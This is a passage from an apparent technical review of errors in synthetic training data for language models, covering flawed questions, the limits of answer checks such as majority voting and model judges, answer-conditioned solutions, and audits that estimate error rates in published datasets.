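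One of their examples shows how hard it can be to say which answer is right. A company earns £30 on each unit of product A and £10 on each unit of B. A unit of A takes 6 hours to make and a unit of B takes 3, and the company has 40 hours a week. It must make at least three times as much B as A. A unit of A takes up four times the storage space of a unit of B, and the company can store at most four units of A. What is the highest possible profit? The problem does not settle whether the company can make fractions of a unit, or whether B competes with A for the storage space. Working through the combinations gives four answers:

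| | Fractions allowed | Whole units only |
|---|---|---|
| A and B share the storage space | £146.67 | £140 |
| The storage limit applies to A alone | £160 | £150 |

Zhang and colleagues changed the answer from 146.67 to 160, which still requires the company to make two and two-thirds units of A. The experts' usual fix for such problems included adding a sentence on whether fractions are allowed. Without that sentence, a corrected answer only reflects a different reading of the question.

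The training sets were too large to check by hand. For the 2,700 problems in OR-Instruct, the team made use of the fact that OpenAI's reasoning models tended to invent sensible values for missing data when they wrote a program. The team extracted these values, and o4-mini added them to the question so that it contained everything the program used. For example, one scheduling problem originally required a specific machine for each operation without specifying which, and the repaired version assigns every operation to a machine. This process flagged 180 problems as incomplete, and experts verified the added values.

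For OptMATH, the team generated new instances in each of 53 problem classes and had GPT-OSS-120B describe them in words. They removed instances with no solution and inspected three per class. The same model then attempted each problem in both datasets 64 times, with short warnings about common mistakes in that problem's class, and the team kept the majority answer. In OR-Instruct, 602 of the 2,700 final answers changed. Some of the 602 original answers may have been correct, since the new answers also came from a vote.

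Fine-tuning on the original data made the student model, GPT-OSS-20B, worse. It scored 68.2% on the cleaned test sets before training, 57.9% after supervised fine-tuning on the original data and 81.7% after fine-tuning on the repaired data. The repaired set also had new solutions from a stronger generator, so the 23.8-point gap cannot be attributed to the faulty questions alone. To separate the effects, Zhang and colleagues undid parts of the repair one at a time. The score fell when they left the missing data in OR-Instruct unfilled, kept the original OptMATH questions, used a single solution instead of a vote, omitted the warnings, or selected solutions that matched the old answers. Repairing the questions therefore helped even with the better solution method in place.

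### Checking questions before answering them

Asking a model whether a question is sound is a simple safeguard, but a mediocre one. *MathDebugger* (Liang, Qiang and colleagues, 2025) found that the best models judged about 76% of questions correctly on a test set in which half were faulty.

*Let's Verify Math Questions Step by Step* (Shen, Liang and colleagues, 2025) splits the judgement into five checks, and a question must pass all of them. A model first looks for stray instructions or leaked answers, then for language errors. Next, it breaks the question into single conditions and tests whether each is possible by itself, which would rule out a negative area, for example. It then tests whether all the conditions can hold together and whether they are enough to determine the answer.

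The team tested the method on 2,147 model-written questions that experts had labelled, of which 1,299 were sound. They had deliberately selected a pool rich in faults. Contradictions were the most common fault, with 300 cases, and 115 questions lacked a condition. Precision here is the share of accepted questions that are sound, and recall is the share of sound questions that the filter accepts. When DeepSeek-R1 judged the questions directly, its precision was 78.0%. The five checks raised it to 86.7%, and requiring several models to agree raised it further:

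| Rule for accepting a question | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Accept everything | 60.5% | 100% |
| DeepSeek-R1 accepts it | 86.7% | 68.9% |
| Two models both accept it | 89.6% | 62.7% |
| Three models all accept it | 91.4% | 61.5% |
| Five models all accept it | 92.4% | 50.8% |

The strictest rule still let through 54 faulty questions and threw away half of the sound ones. Precision also depends on how many questions were faulty to begin with. If $f$ is the faulty share, $r$ the recall and $q$ the share of faulty questions that the filter accepts, then

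$$\text{precision} = \frac{(1-f)\,r}{(1-f)\,r + f q}$$

DeepSeek-R1 accepted 137 of the 848 faulty questions, so $q$ is about 0.16. If only 10% of the questions in a dataset were faulty and the faults were equally easy to spot, the same filter would have a precision of about 97%. It would still discard almost a third of the sound questions.

The questions that filters discard may be valuable. In *FLAMES*, Seegmiller, Mehta and colleagues (2025) used a simpler filter, having Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct judge whether each human-written problem in the MATH test set was solvable. It rejected 30% of the problems overall and half of those at the highest difficulty level.

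Other methods build the question around a known answer. *RV-Syn* (2025) runs a calculation first, has a model turn it into a word problem with a worked solution, and discards the pair if the solution does not reach the calculated answer. *ReverseMath* (2026) reverses existing problems, much as the MetaMath team did, but its verifier can also report that the problem has no unique answer or gives the hidden number away. Otherwise, the verifier must find the hidden number. In the tile problem, a verifier that assumed a square room would usually fail this test, because the original room would also have to be square.

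When a question comes without an answer, some recent pipelines at least judge the question separately from the solution. The verifier in *Verifier-Backed Hard Problem Generation for Mathematical Reasoning* checks whether a problem has enough information for a single answer, and rejects any problem whose intended answer is "no solution". *Code2Math* (2026) uses a separate agent told to challenge the problem and look for contradictions.

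### What faulty questions do to the student

Seegmiller and colleagues nearly separated the effect of faulty questions from that of wrong solutions. They fine-tuned DeepSeek-Math-7B on 150,000 model-written problems, using the first solution to each, and it averaged 73.0% on GSM8K and MATH. When they trained it only on the problems that passed the solvability filter, which removed more than half, it averaged 71.2%. To control for the size of the training set, they also compared random subsets of 45,000 problems. The model scored 69.4% with the filter and 69.6% without it.

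The result could mean that faulty questions do little harm, which is plausible because the loss leaves out the question and an invented room width can still lead to correct arithmetic. It could also mean that the filter, which rejects so many sound problems, barely lowered the share of faulty ones. In that case, the experiment would be weak evidence about their effect.

The same team also found that using a weaker model to write the questions lowered the student's MATH score by 1.5 points, while using a weaker model to write the solutions lowered it by 7.1. On GSM8K, both changes slightly raised the score. Solutions seem to matter more than questions on competition problems, although changing the model that writes the questions also changes the difficulty and variety of the problems. The OptiMind result suggests that question faults matter more where a missing table of costs leaves the problem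 underspecified.

Accuracy on well-posed tests also cannot show whether a student model has learned to invent missing conditions. Fan and colleagues found that distillation passes on the habit of reasoning at length about unanswerable questions. On the altered GSM8K problems, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct declined to answer 44.0% of the time, compared with 24.6% for the version of Qwen2.5-32B distilled from DeepSeek-R1. The two models also differ in other parts of their training, so the DeepSeek-R1 traces may not explain the whole difference. Huang and colleagues found that fine-tuning can teach a model to ask for missing information, but that including long reasoning in the training responses can weaken this ability.

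## What answer checks let through

A generator gets some solutions wrong even when the question is sound, so developers use an answer check to filter them out. Every check accepts some wrong solutions and rejects some correct ones. Matching to a known answer and majority voting compare only final answers, so a solution can pass despite false steps. A judging model or reward model also evaluates the steps, but it can misjudge them.

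| Check | Solutions it keeps | Errors that pass | Correct solutions it loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match to a known answer | Those whose final answer equals the stored one | Right answers by wrong steps; answers that repeat a mistake in the stored answer | Answers in an unexpected form; correct answers where the stored one is wrong |
| Majority vote | Those that end in the most common answer | Errors that most attempts repeat | Correct answers in the minority |
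| Running code | Programs that pass the tests | Faults that appear only on untested inputs | Programs that run too slowly or meet a faulty test |
| Judging model | Those that the model labels correct | Errors that the judge overlooks or shares | Correct solutions by an unusual method |
| Reward model that scores steps | Those whose steps all score above a threshold | False steps that look normal | Correct solutions with one oddly written step |

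A program that compares final answers as text rejects 0.5 when the stored answer is 1/2. Software that compares the mathematical values avoids this mistake, but it still needs to find the final answer in the response.

### Why hard questions keep more errors

Suppose that a check passes 98% of correct solutions and 15% of wrong ones. If a generator writes 10,000 solutions and 70% of them are correct, the check keeps 6,860 of the 7,000 correct solutions and 450 of the 3,000 wrong ones. About 6% of the kept solutions are then wrong. The result is much worse when the generator is less accurate:

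| Correct before the check | Correct solutions kept | Wrong solutions kept | Wrong share of those kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 6,860 | 450 | 6% |
| 30% | 2,940 | 1,050 | 26% |
| 5% | 490 | 1,425 | 74% |

The calculation is the same as for the precision of a question filter. The check is equally good in all three rows, but the wrong share rises because harder questions produce more wrong solutions, some of which pass, and fewer correct ones. A low error rate across a whole dataset can therefore hide a high one among the hardest questions, which are often the ones developers most want.

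Extra attempts at the hard questions make the problem worse. If a developer keeps generating until each group has 1,000 passing solutions, the group at 70% contributes about 60 wrong solutions and the group at 30% about 260.

Even strong generators sometimes get only about 5% of their solutions fully right. For *Hard2Verify* (2025), a test of step checking on difficult open-ended mathematics, human annotators checked 200 solutions by GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 and marked 780 of the 1,860 steps as wrong. Only 4 of Claude Sonnet 4's 72 solutions were correct throughout. Newer models would probably do better on the same problems, but developers can always move on to harder ones.

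A second check helps only if it catches errors the first one misses. In the 30% case, a second check with the same pass rates and unrelated mistakes would reduce the share of wrong solutions from 26% to about 5%. If both checks missed the same errors, the second would remove no wrong solutions.

### Right answers by wrong steps

A final-answer match rejects almost all solutions with a wrong final answer, but it accepts many that reach the right answer through faulty reasoning. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Right Is Not Enough*, measured how often this happens on olympiad-style problems. Two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, attempted 146 problems with a definite answer, and mathematics graduate students with competition experience reviewed every solution in three rounds. The models reached the right answer in 117 cases, but the reasoning was sound in only 58 of those (49.6%).

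The rate varied with the source of the problems. On preliminary rounds of the Chinese olympiad, 53.8% of the correct answers had sound reasoning. On problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, none of the 13 did. On problems from OpenMathReasoning, a dataset that developers use for fine-tuning, the share was 57.7%. (The paper's introduction gives 57.7% as the flawed share, but its table and counts show that this is the sound share.)

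The annotators failed a solution if any step did not follow from the question and the previous steps, so spotting a pattern and guessing the rest counted as a fault even when the guess was right. This strict standard suits olympiad problems, where most of the work is proving the answer. The rate is weak evidence about school word problems, which leave less room for guessing.

In *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025) sorted faults in the reasoning behind correct answers into six kinds. The answers came from a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model trained with reinforcement learning that rewarded only the final answer.

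| Fault | Example | Count |
|---|---|---|
| Unchecked condition | Dividing by $x$ without ruling out $x=0$, when the solution happens to be $x=2$ | 34 |
| Numerical coincidence | Cancelling the sixes in 16/64 to get 1/4 | 22 |
| Generalising from a few cases | Testing $n=1,2,3$ and declaring a rule true for all $n$ | 21 |
| "Miracle step" | Writing the correct $x=1003$ after some confused steps that do not lead to it | 21 |
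| Unproved assumption | Treating a triangle as equilateral, when the largest one happens to be equilateral | 18 |
| Error that does not affect the answer | Finding $x=-5$ instead of 5, when the question asks for $\lvert x\rvert$ | 15 |

Some of these faults are more serious than others. A solution that forgets to rule out $x=0$ still uses a method that usually works. Cancelling the 6s in 16/64 gives the correct answer, 1/4, but cancelling digits almost never works for other fractions. A student model that learned to do it would wrongly simplify 12/24 to 1/4.

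One solution contained three of the faults, but a check that compares only final answers accepts it. The problem was to find all pairs of functions that satisfy an equation for every positive integer $n$. After two failed attempts, the model wrote down the correct pair, $f(n)=n$ and $g(n)=1$, without deriving it. It tested the pair only for $n=1$. When it argued that no other pair exists, it calculated $f(f(n))$ as $n^2$ instead of $n$.

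Miracle steps may come from memory. When Mang and colleagues made the model answer without reasoning, the correct answer was among its 64 most probable answers for 83% of the problems with miracle steps and 63% of those with other faults. Guessing couldn't explain these rates because the possible answers were too varied, so the researchers think the model's original training data probably included some of the problems and their answers. Generators that work on well-known seed questions could also recall answers, and a check against the known answer can't distinguish recall from a derivation.

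Stronger models make these mistakes less often. Mang and colleagues chose 32 questions on which the small model had reached the right answer only by faulty reasoning. Right answers came from wrong steps in 4 of 29 cases for GPT-5, 8 of 27 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 11 of 26 for Claude Sonnet 4 and 12 of 25 for o4-mini. The rates would be lower on ordinary questions, because the team selected questions that tend to produce this fault.

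### When a wrong answer wins the vote

A majority vote needs no stored answer, but it assumes that the generator is right more often than it makes any one mistake. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, separate two ways for a vote to fail. Suppose that a question has two possible answers and that each attempt is right with probability $p$. By bad luck, a vote among $m$ attempts can produce the answer that the model gives less often overall. The probability of this is at most

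$$e^{-2m\left(p-\frac{1}{2}\right)^2}$$

and it shrinks quickly as $m$ grows. The vote can also fail because the model's usual answer is wrong, and extra attempts then make the failure more certain. With $p=0.6$, the vote is wrong about 25% of the time with 11 attempts and 2% with 101. With $p=0.4$, it is wrong about 75% of the time with 11 attempts and 98% with 101.

Voting is safer for most mathematics questions because they have many possible answers. A correct answer reached by 30% of the attempts still wins if the wrong attempts scatter over dozens of different numbers, but it loses if 35% of the attempts make the same carry error or misread the question in the same way.

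Wang and colleagues observed an extreme case when they trained a small Qwen model to prefer its own majority answers on the 30 AIME 2025 competition problems. Nearly all the majority answers were wrong. During training, the share of attempts that agreed with the majority approached 100%, while the model's accuracy fell to zero.

Some researchers try to keep only reliable votes. *What If Consensus Lies?* (2026) describes a rule that accepts an answer only if it has enough support and a clear lead over the runner-up. The rule removes split votes, along with correct answers to hard questions on which the generator's answers vary, but it cannot remove a wrong answer that most attempts share. *Dual Consensus* (2026) targets those wrong answers by taking a second vote with a copy of the model that has partly unlearned its most common answer. This assumes that unlearning suppresses wrong answers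 more than correct ones.

The votes can also come from different models, but even models from different families tend to fail on the same questions. In Liu (2026), *LLMs as a Jury*, the correlation between errors was 0.68 for repeated attempts by one model, 0.52 for models from the same family and 0.47 for models from different families. A correlation of 0 would mean that the voters' errors are unrelated, and 1 that they always fall on the same questions.

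Liu derives what this means for a panel of $M$ voters with average accuracy $a$ and error correlation $\rho$:

$$P(\text{all } M \text{ wrong}) = \prod_{j=0}^{M-1}\frac{(1-a)k+j}{k+j}, \qquad k=\frac{1}{\rho}-1$$

If four voters are each right 70% of the time and their errors are independent, all four will be wrong on $0.3^4$, or 0.8%, of the questions. With a correlation of 0.47 between their errors, the formula gives about 11%, and with 0.68 it gives about 18%.

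These failures produce a wrong vote only if the wrong answers match. If each voter that is wrong gives the same popular wrong answer with probability $s$, the probability that all four agree on it is the result above multiplied by $s^4$. At a correlation of 0.47, that is 0.7% of questions when $s$ is 0.5 and 7.5% when $s$ is 0.9.

In Liu's tests with Qwen3-235B, DeepSeek-V3.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Kimi-K2.5, all four models gave the same wrong answer to 0.4% of the problems in MATH-500, a sample from the MATH test set. The rate was 1.4% on GSM8K, 3.0% on the graduate science questions in GPQA and 14.3% on MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice questions with up to ten options. Wrong answers are more likely to coincide when there are only a few options. Some of the shared errors on GPQA came from a common habit, such as giving a quantity in the usual textbook unit when the question required another.

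Agreement between models is much stronger evidence that an answer is correct in some subjects than in others. When the four models agreed, they were right 99.5% of the time on MATH-500, but only 76.9% on GPQA and 70.2% on MMLU-Pro.

Law seems to resemble science more than mathematics in how often models share wrong answers. According to *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that answered a multiple-choice question wrongly chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A vote among 15 models reached 84.3% accuracy, while the best single model reached 90.5%. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model answered correctly, but the vote often produced a wrong answer that several models shared.

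### Running the code

When the sample is a program, developers can run it on test inputs and compare the outputs with the expected ones. This check can miss errors on inputs that the tests leave out. For example, a program that finds the largest number in a list might start with 0 as the largest so far and replace it whenever it meets a bigger number. It correctly gives 8 for the list 3, 8, 5, but for the list −4, −2 it gives 0, which isn't in the list. If every test uses positive numbers, the faulty program passes and enters the training set.

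Developers can look for such faults without knowing the expected outputs. In Liu's study, several models wrote a program for each task in HumanEval+, a set of short Python exercises, and Liu compared the programs' outputs on the same inputs. The programs passed separate tests 95.2% of the time when all the outputs agreed and 52.9% of the time when they didn't. Keeping only programs whose outputs all agreed would therefore remove many faulty programs, but also many correct ones.

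For a worked solution in mathematics, running code checks only the calculation.

### Models as judges

A judging model receives the question and the complete solution, sometimes with a reference solution, and decides whether the solution is correct. It can in principle catch faults that a final-answer match cannot, such as bad reasoning behind a correct medical diagnosis, but in practice judges miss many errors.

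The MathDebugger test set, which Liang and colleagues also used to test question checking, contains 2,000 model-written solutions to sound questions. Three models of very different strength, from a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters to one with 72 billion, wrote the solutions, some in words and some as programs. Thirty graduate students in science and engineering labelled the solutions, and ten reviewers checked the labels. Because the models made the errors themselves, the test is closer to the real task than tests with injected errors.

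The annotators found 610 wrong solutions and sorted them by the first error in each. In 317, it was a logic error, such as a wrong equation or a forgotten case. In 232, it was a computing error, meaning a wrong calculation from a correct equation. In the remaining 61, it was an error of expression, such as an incomplete answer.

Liang and colleagues tested 14 language models as judges. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct was the most accurate on the simple problems, at 82.4%, and OpenAI's o1 was the most accurate on the challenging ones, at 78.6%. These scores are less impressive than they look, because a judge that accepted every solution would have scored 79.6% on the simple problems and 62.8% on the challenging ones, the shares of solutions that were correct.

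Each judge's pass rates can be calculated from the published scores and the numbers of correct and wrong solutions. On the simple problems, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct accepted about 92% of the correct solutions and 54% of the wrong ones. On the challenging problems, o1 accepted about 79% of the correct solutions and 22% of the wrong ones. o1 was much stricter, but it rejected about a fifth of the correct solutions. If 30% of the solutions in a dataset were correct and a judge with o1's pass rates filtered them, roughly 40% of the remaining solutions would still be wrong.

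The judges date from 2024 and 2025, so these figures probably understate what current models can do. A model that is good at solving problems is also not necessarily good at judging solutions. In this test, Qwen2.5-Math-72B, which had extra training in mathematics, judged solutions less accurately than the general version of the same model on both sets of problems.

Calculation errors can be especially hard to detect. In *Evaluating Mathematical Reasoning of Large Language Models*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 insert nine types of error into correct solutions, then tested several models as judges. GPT-4 detected 94% of the errors on average but only 68% of the calculation errors. The result comes from an old model and deliberately inserted errors, but it fits the evidence that models' own miscalculations tend to be close to the right value.

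Models often fail to locate an error even when they are given a reference solution. In *LLMs cannot spot math errors*, Srivatsa, Maurya and Kochmar (2025) asked models to find the first wrong step in solutions known to be wrong. With the reference solution in the prompt, the best model found it in 64% of the solutions to school problems and 50% of those to competition problems. Without the reference, the best results were 55% and 43%. One difficulty is that the two solutions may take different routes, so their steps may not line up. Judging each step separately can help. Guo and colleagues used this method to raise Gemini 2.0 Flash's F1 score at identifying flawed solutions from 75.9 to 83.4. F1 combines the share of flawed solutions that were caught with the share of flagged solutions that were actually flawed.

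A process reward model is trained specifically to score each step of a solution. Developers can discard any solution whose lowest step score falls below a threshold. In the MathDebugger test, the best of three such models reached 76.4% on the simple problems and 75.0% on the challenging ones, no better than the general judges. But Liang and colleagues gave it each solution as a single step, whereas it normally scores steps separately.

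Liu reports a newer comparison, on a slightly different task. Qwen3-235B wrote 12 solutions to each question, and each method had to choose one of them. The table gives the percentage of questions for which the chosen solution had the right answer.

| How the solution was chosen | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote among the 12 | 95.2 | 36.7 | 33.3 |
| Scores from Qwen3-235B itself | 93.2 | 30.0 | 26.3 |
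| Step scores from Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | 94.6 | 50.0 | 32.3 |
| Vote among different models | 96.6 | 56.7 | 35.9 |
| Perfect choice | 98.6 | 56.7 | 53.0 |

The generator was the worst judge of its own solutions and did worse than a simple vote on all three sets, probably because a model that misinterprets a question while solving it tends to do so again while judging. The step scores beat the vote only on AIME 2024, and only by four problems out of 30. The reward model had trained on mathematics, whereas GPQA consists of science questions. A vote among different models did best on every set, but on GPQA it still fell far short of choosing perfectly.

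The comparison suggests that developers should use a judge from a different model family than the generator. That reduces shared errors but doesn't eliminate them, because the correlation across families is still 0.47. Choosing one of 12 solutions is also easier than filtering in one respect, because a filter must sometimes reject all 12.

### Solutions written towards a known answer

When a model keeps failing a question, developers can still use the question for training by giving the model the correct answer and having it write a solution. These answer-conditioned solutions almost always pass a final-answer match, because the model was given the answer it had to reach. The practice goes back to the Self-Taught Reasoner (STaR), which Zelikman and colleagues introduced in 2022. In STaR, a model first tries the questions without help. When it fails one, it gets the answer as a hint and writes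 a justification. It then trains on all the solutions that reach the correct answer.

A model given the answer as a hint may force its solution to match. When Srivatsa and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-72B-Math a flawed solution and the reference solution and asked for a corrected version, it often left the first error in place and added further false steps to reach the reference answer. In one case, the model could get the step right when it solved the problem on its own.

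*Answer-Conditioned Chains of Thought Degrade Verifiable-Reasoning Distillation in Large Language Models* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, July 2026) measured how fine-tuning on solutions written with the answer in the prompt affects a model. The researchers had Qwen3-8B, a reasoning model, write two sets of solutions to 935 mathematics problems. For the first set, the prompt contained only the problem. For the second, it also contained the answer and a request for reasoning that arrives at it. The researchers kept only solutions with the correct final answer and fine-tuned a separate copy of Qwen3-8B on each set.

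The copy trained on the ordinary solutions scored 95.1% on MATH-500, practically the same as the 95.2% before training. The copy trained on the answer-conditioned solutions scored 78.9%. Each copy's score is an average of three training runs. The drop was larger on harder problems, ranging from 4.9 points on GSM8K to 27.2 points on the AIME problems of 2024 and 2025. Length does not explain the drop. The answer-conditioned solutions were shorter, but the model still scored 95.0% when trained on ordinary solutions cut to the same lengths.

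Lee and colleagues then kept the answer in the prompt and changed the instruction:

| Prompt for the generator | Student's score on MATH-500 |
|---|---|
| Answer hidden | 95.1 |
| Answer shown, with a request to reach it | 78.9 |
| Answer shown, with a request to derive it first and reveal it at the end | 90.7 |
| Answer shown, with either of two neutral instructions | 93.7 and 94.3 |

Seeing the answer lowered the student's score by about a point, and the request to work towards it caused most of the damage. With that request, 47.4% of the solutions stated the answer within the first fifth of the reasoning, compared with 26.6% when the answer was hidden.

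To test whether these early statements mattered, the team split the 935 answer-conditioned solutions into 438 with an early statement and 497 without, and trained a student on each group. The first student scored 64.2% and the second 86.2%. The two groups contain different problems, so the team also trained students on the ordinary solutions to each group's problems. Those students scored 94.0% and 94.8%, so the choice of problems explains little of the gap. These four scores come from one training run each. Over three runs, the gap averaged 16.9 points after subtracting the effect of the problems.

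Deleting one line from each of the 438 solutions, the line that first stated the answer, raised the score from 64.2% to 88.8%. That line made up about 1.4% of a typical solution. Removing the solutions that stated the answer early helped less, since the remaining ones still lowered the student's score by 8.6 points.

The researchers attribute the harm to the generator's access to the answer. An ordinary solution $c$ is drawn from $P(c \mid q)$, the model's distribution over solutions given the question $q$. An answer-conditioned solution is drawn from $P(c \mid q, a)$, where $a$ is the answer. At test time the student has only $q$, so it can state the right answer early only by guessing. The student trained on answer-conditioned solutions still named its answer early more often, in 48.7% of its test solutions against 36.5% for the student with ordinary training. It also failed to finish with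 a usable answer on 7.4% of the problems, against 0.4%.

Across eight models trained on their own solutions, the loss ranged from 1.2 to 29.8 points. It was larger for models whose early statements increased more when they saw the answer ($r=0.96$). Developers could measure that increase on a small batch of solutions before training. Most of the eight results come from a single training run, and none of the models had more than 14 billion parameters.

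The harm extended to code. Qwen3-8B wrote programs for 379 short exercises, both with and without seeing a reference program, and the team kept only programs that passed all the tests. The student trained on programs written with the reference passed 58.8% of the problems in MBPP+, a set of similar exercises, while the student trained on programs written without it passed 68.3%. The mathematics students did not differ reliably on multiple-choice tests. Ordinary training led to scores of 37.6% on GPQA and 54.8% on a general knowledge test, and answer-conditioned training led to 40.2% and 54.0%.

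Using the hint only where the generator has failed, as STaR does, reduced the harm but did not remove it. Lee and colleagues added these rescued solutions to the ordinary ones until the rescued solutions made up 45.8% of the set. The student's score on MATH-500 fell from 95.2% to 91.2%. Another model, which had more room to improve, dropped by 1.5 points. The rescued problems were new and harder, but in both cases this did not make up for the harm from training on solutions written with the hint.

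Results for occasional hints were more favourable in *Recursive Offline Distillation via Entropy Gain Sampling and Answer Mixing* (Goncharov, Vyazhev and colleagues, October 2026). The researchers trained three student models of 3 to 4 billion parameters on reasoning traces from DeepSeek V4 models about MMLU-Pro questions. They compared five ways of making the traces: using every unaided trace, using only those with correct answers, having the generator explain the known answer every time, replacing only the wrong traces with such explanations, and showing the generator the answer only after it had failed so that it could correct its own reasoning.

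Explaining the known answer every time made the students worse. Correcting only the failed traces gave an average accuracy of 52.5%, compared with 51.6% for the unaided traces. This small advantage disappeared when the students had half as many tokens for reasoning (52.7% against 52.8%).

Constant hints caused harm here on a multiple-choice test, where Lee and colleagues had found none. The training data may explain the difference. Their students trained on mathematics and saw multiple-choice questions only in the test, while these students trained on explanations of multiple-choice answers. Both experiments suggest letting the generator attempt the question before it sees the answer. An explanation of a known answer may include no attempt to find it, whereas a corrected trace begins with one.

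## How many errors published datasets contain

Pass rates only predict how many wrong solutions will pass a check, so finding out how many a finished dataset contains requires examining a sample of it. Such audits have reported error rates from below 1% to 84%. Much of that range comes from differences in what the auditors counted as an error and who judged the samples.

### The first instruction datasets

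When Wang and colleagues released Self-Instruct, one of them labelled 200 random instructions, each with one of the input-output pairs GPT-3 had written for it. The instruction described a valid task in 92% of the samples and the input was suitable in 79%, but the output was correct and acceptable in only 58%. All three parts were valid in 54%.

*Unnatural Instructions* (2022) describes a similar dataset of about 68,000 samples from text-davinci-002, a later OpenAI model. The researchers checked 200 samples by hand and found 113 (56.5%) correct. Among the other 87 samples, 43 had a wrong output, 35 had an input that did not match the instruction and 9 had an incomprehensible instruction.

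The share of samples with any fault is similar in this dataset (43.5%) and in Wang and colleagues' (46%), each with a margin of about seven points either way. The shares with wrong outputs, 21.5% and 42%, are harder to compare because the teams counted differently. Wang and colleagues judged the output of every sample, including those with a bad input, while the second team recorded only one fault for each faulty sample.

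Human auditors also make mistakes. One sample in *Unnatural Instructions* was supposed to include a list of countries and their capitals but contained only a clue about a capital city on two continents. The researchers marked the input as faulty but said that the output, Istanbul, fitted the clue, even though the capital of Turkey is Ankara.

For *CoachLM* (2023), 17 professional language experts examined 6,000 random samples from Alpaca, which was generated by a stronger model. They set aside 1,088 as unsuitable and revised 2,301 of the remaining 4,900 or so. That 47% is similar to the earlier rates, but the experts had to bring every sample up to a score of 95 out of 100 on criteria that included warmth and richness, and the most common change to a response was to expand it. Only 6.7% of the revisions, or about 3% of the 4,900 samples, mainly corrected miscalculations, factual mistakes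 or violations of common sense. The true share of samples with such errors is probably higher, because another category of revisions mixed correctness with relevance and readability, and the experts had set aside specialist questions such as the chords of an E minor scale.

Volunteers also corrected Alpaca, partly by hand and partly with rules, and released the result as AlpacaDataCleaned. Weber-Genzel, Litschko and colleagues (2023), in *DONKII*, took 300 original samples that were missing from the cleaned version and paired each with the most similar cleaned one. Three of the researchers judged the pairs without knowing which sample was which and labelled 146 samples as clearly erroneous. In one of their examples, the instruction is to identify the species of a bird in a picture, but there is no picture, and the response is "Western Great Egret". The 146 samples are weak evidence of the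 error rate in Alpaca as a whole, because the team drew only on entries that the volunteers had already changed or removed.

The cleaned version of Alpaca still has faults. In *Under the Surface*, Das, de Langis and colleagues (2024) annotated 200 samples from each of four model-written instruction sets. They give an example from cleaned Alpaca that asks for a description of a missing photo. They count it as an error even though the response, that the model cannot view photos, is sensible. Across the four sets, they found more errors in closed tasks, which have a specific objective answer, than in open or creative ones.

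### What 11 errors in 40 samples can show

*Fine-Tuning a 7B Advisor on Free-Tier GPUs* (Hosen, 2025) reports clear factual errors in 11 of 40 randomly chosen answers (27.5%) from a study-abroad adviser dataset. Another random sample of 40 would probably have given a different figure, and a confidence interval shows how much the figure could vary by chance.

Call the true error rate $p$, the observed rate $\hat p$ and the number of samples $n$. The observed rate varies around $p$ with a standard error of $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$, and it falls within 1.96 standard errors of $p$ about 95% of the time. The Wilson interval, which Hosen uses, contains every value of $p$ that satisfies

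$$\frac{|\hat p-p|}{\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}}\le 1.96$$

The observed error rate of 27.5% in 40 samples gives an interval of about 16% to 43% for the true rate. If the true rate were 16.1%, the standard error would be 5.8 points, and the observed rate would lie about 1.96 standard errors above it. If the true rate were 42.8%, the standard error would be 7.8 points, and the observed rate would lie about 1.96 standard errors below it. With 110 errors in 400 samples, the interval would run from 23% to 32%.

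If the true error rate is $p$, a sample of 100 contains no errors with probability $(1-p)^{100}$. This drops to 5% when $p$ is about 3%, so a sample of 100 with no errors can't rule out a rate below about 3% at 95% confidence. Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, use this bound for a judging model that made no mistakes in their last sample of 100.

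Zhu and Kang also show how misleading a very small sample can be. They were checking a collection of answers by Qwen2.5-Math-7B that other researchers had labelled wrong, and 8 of the answers in their first sample of 20 (40%) were correct. Some problems had several valid answers, of which the dataset stored only one, and in other cases the comparison program had failed to recognise the same answer in another form. When they rechecked the whole collection, they removed only 16.4% of it, which is below the entire interval for 8 out of 20 (22% to 61%).

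A confidence interval accounts only for chance in which answers were sampled, not for mistakes in judging them. Hosen had a single Claude model judge the answers, with outside sources for contested claims, and no person checked its verdicts. When Hosen also counted less certain errors, the total was 16 errors in the same 40 answers, with an interval from 26% to 55%.

### Correcting for a judge's mistakes

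Auditors can allow for a judge's mistakes by also labelling some samples by hand. In *Quality Matters*, Iskander, Cohen and colleagues (2024) audited two datasets that teach models to use software tools, ToolBench (125,000 training samples) and ToolAlpaca (4,200). The datasets' developers had generated the samples with ChatGPT. Each sample contains a request and the sequence of tool calls that should fulfil it. In one faulty sample, the user asks for a logo for a blog called "The Creative Mind", but the call leaves the name empty.

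The team used GPT-3.5 to check every sample against six criteria. The request must be specific, coherent and possible to fulfil with the given tools. The calls must contain the right values, do everything the user asked for and leave out unnecessary steps. In ToolBench, 84.0% of samples failed at least one criterion, compared with 44.8% in ToolAlpaca.

The researchers also labelled 50 samples from each dataset by hand. For ToolBench, 89% of the samples that the judge flagged were really faulty (its precision), and it flagged 95% of the faulty ones (its recall). Multiplying the flagged share by the precision gives the share of the dataset that the judge flagged correctly, and dividing by the recall adds the faults it missed:

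$$\text{estimated error rate}=\text{flagged share}\times\frac{\text{precision}}{\text{recall}}$$

For ToolBench this gives 84.0% × 0.89 / 0.95, or about 79%. For ToolAlpaca, with a precision of 74% and a recall of 90%, it gives about 37%. Both figures are rough because 50 samples leave the precision and recall uncertain, but ToolBench's error rate would be very high under any plausible correction. The rate includes samples whose only fault is an unnecessary call, which is a milder problem than a wrong answer.

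A smaller tool-use dataset did much better. *When2Call* (2025) inspected samples by hand after each version of its prompts and adjusted the prompts accordingly. In the last round, it accepted 94% of 150 answers and 82% of 100 questions.

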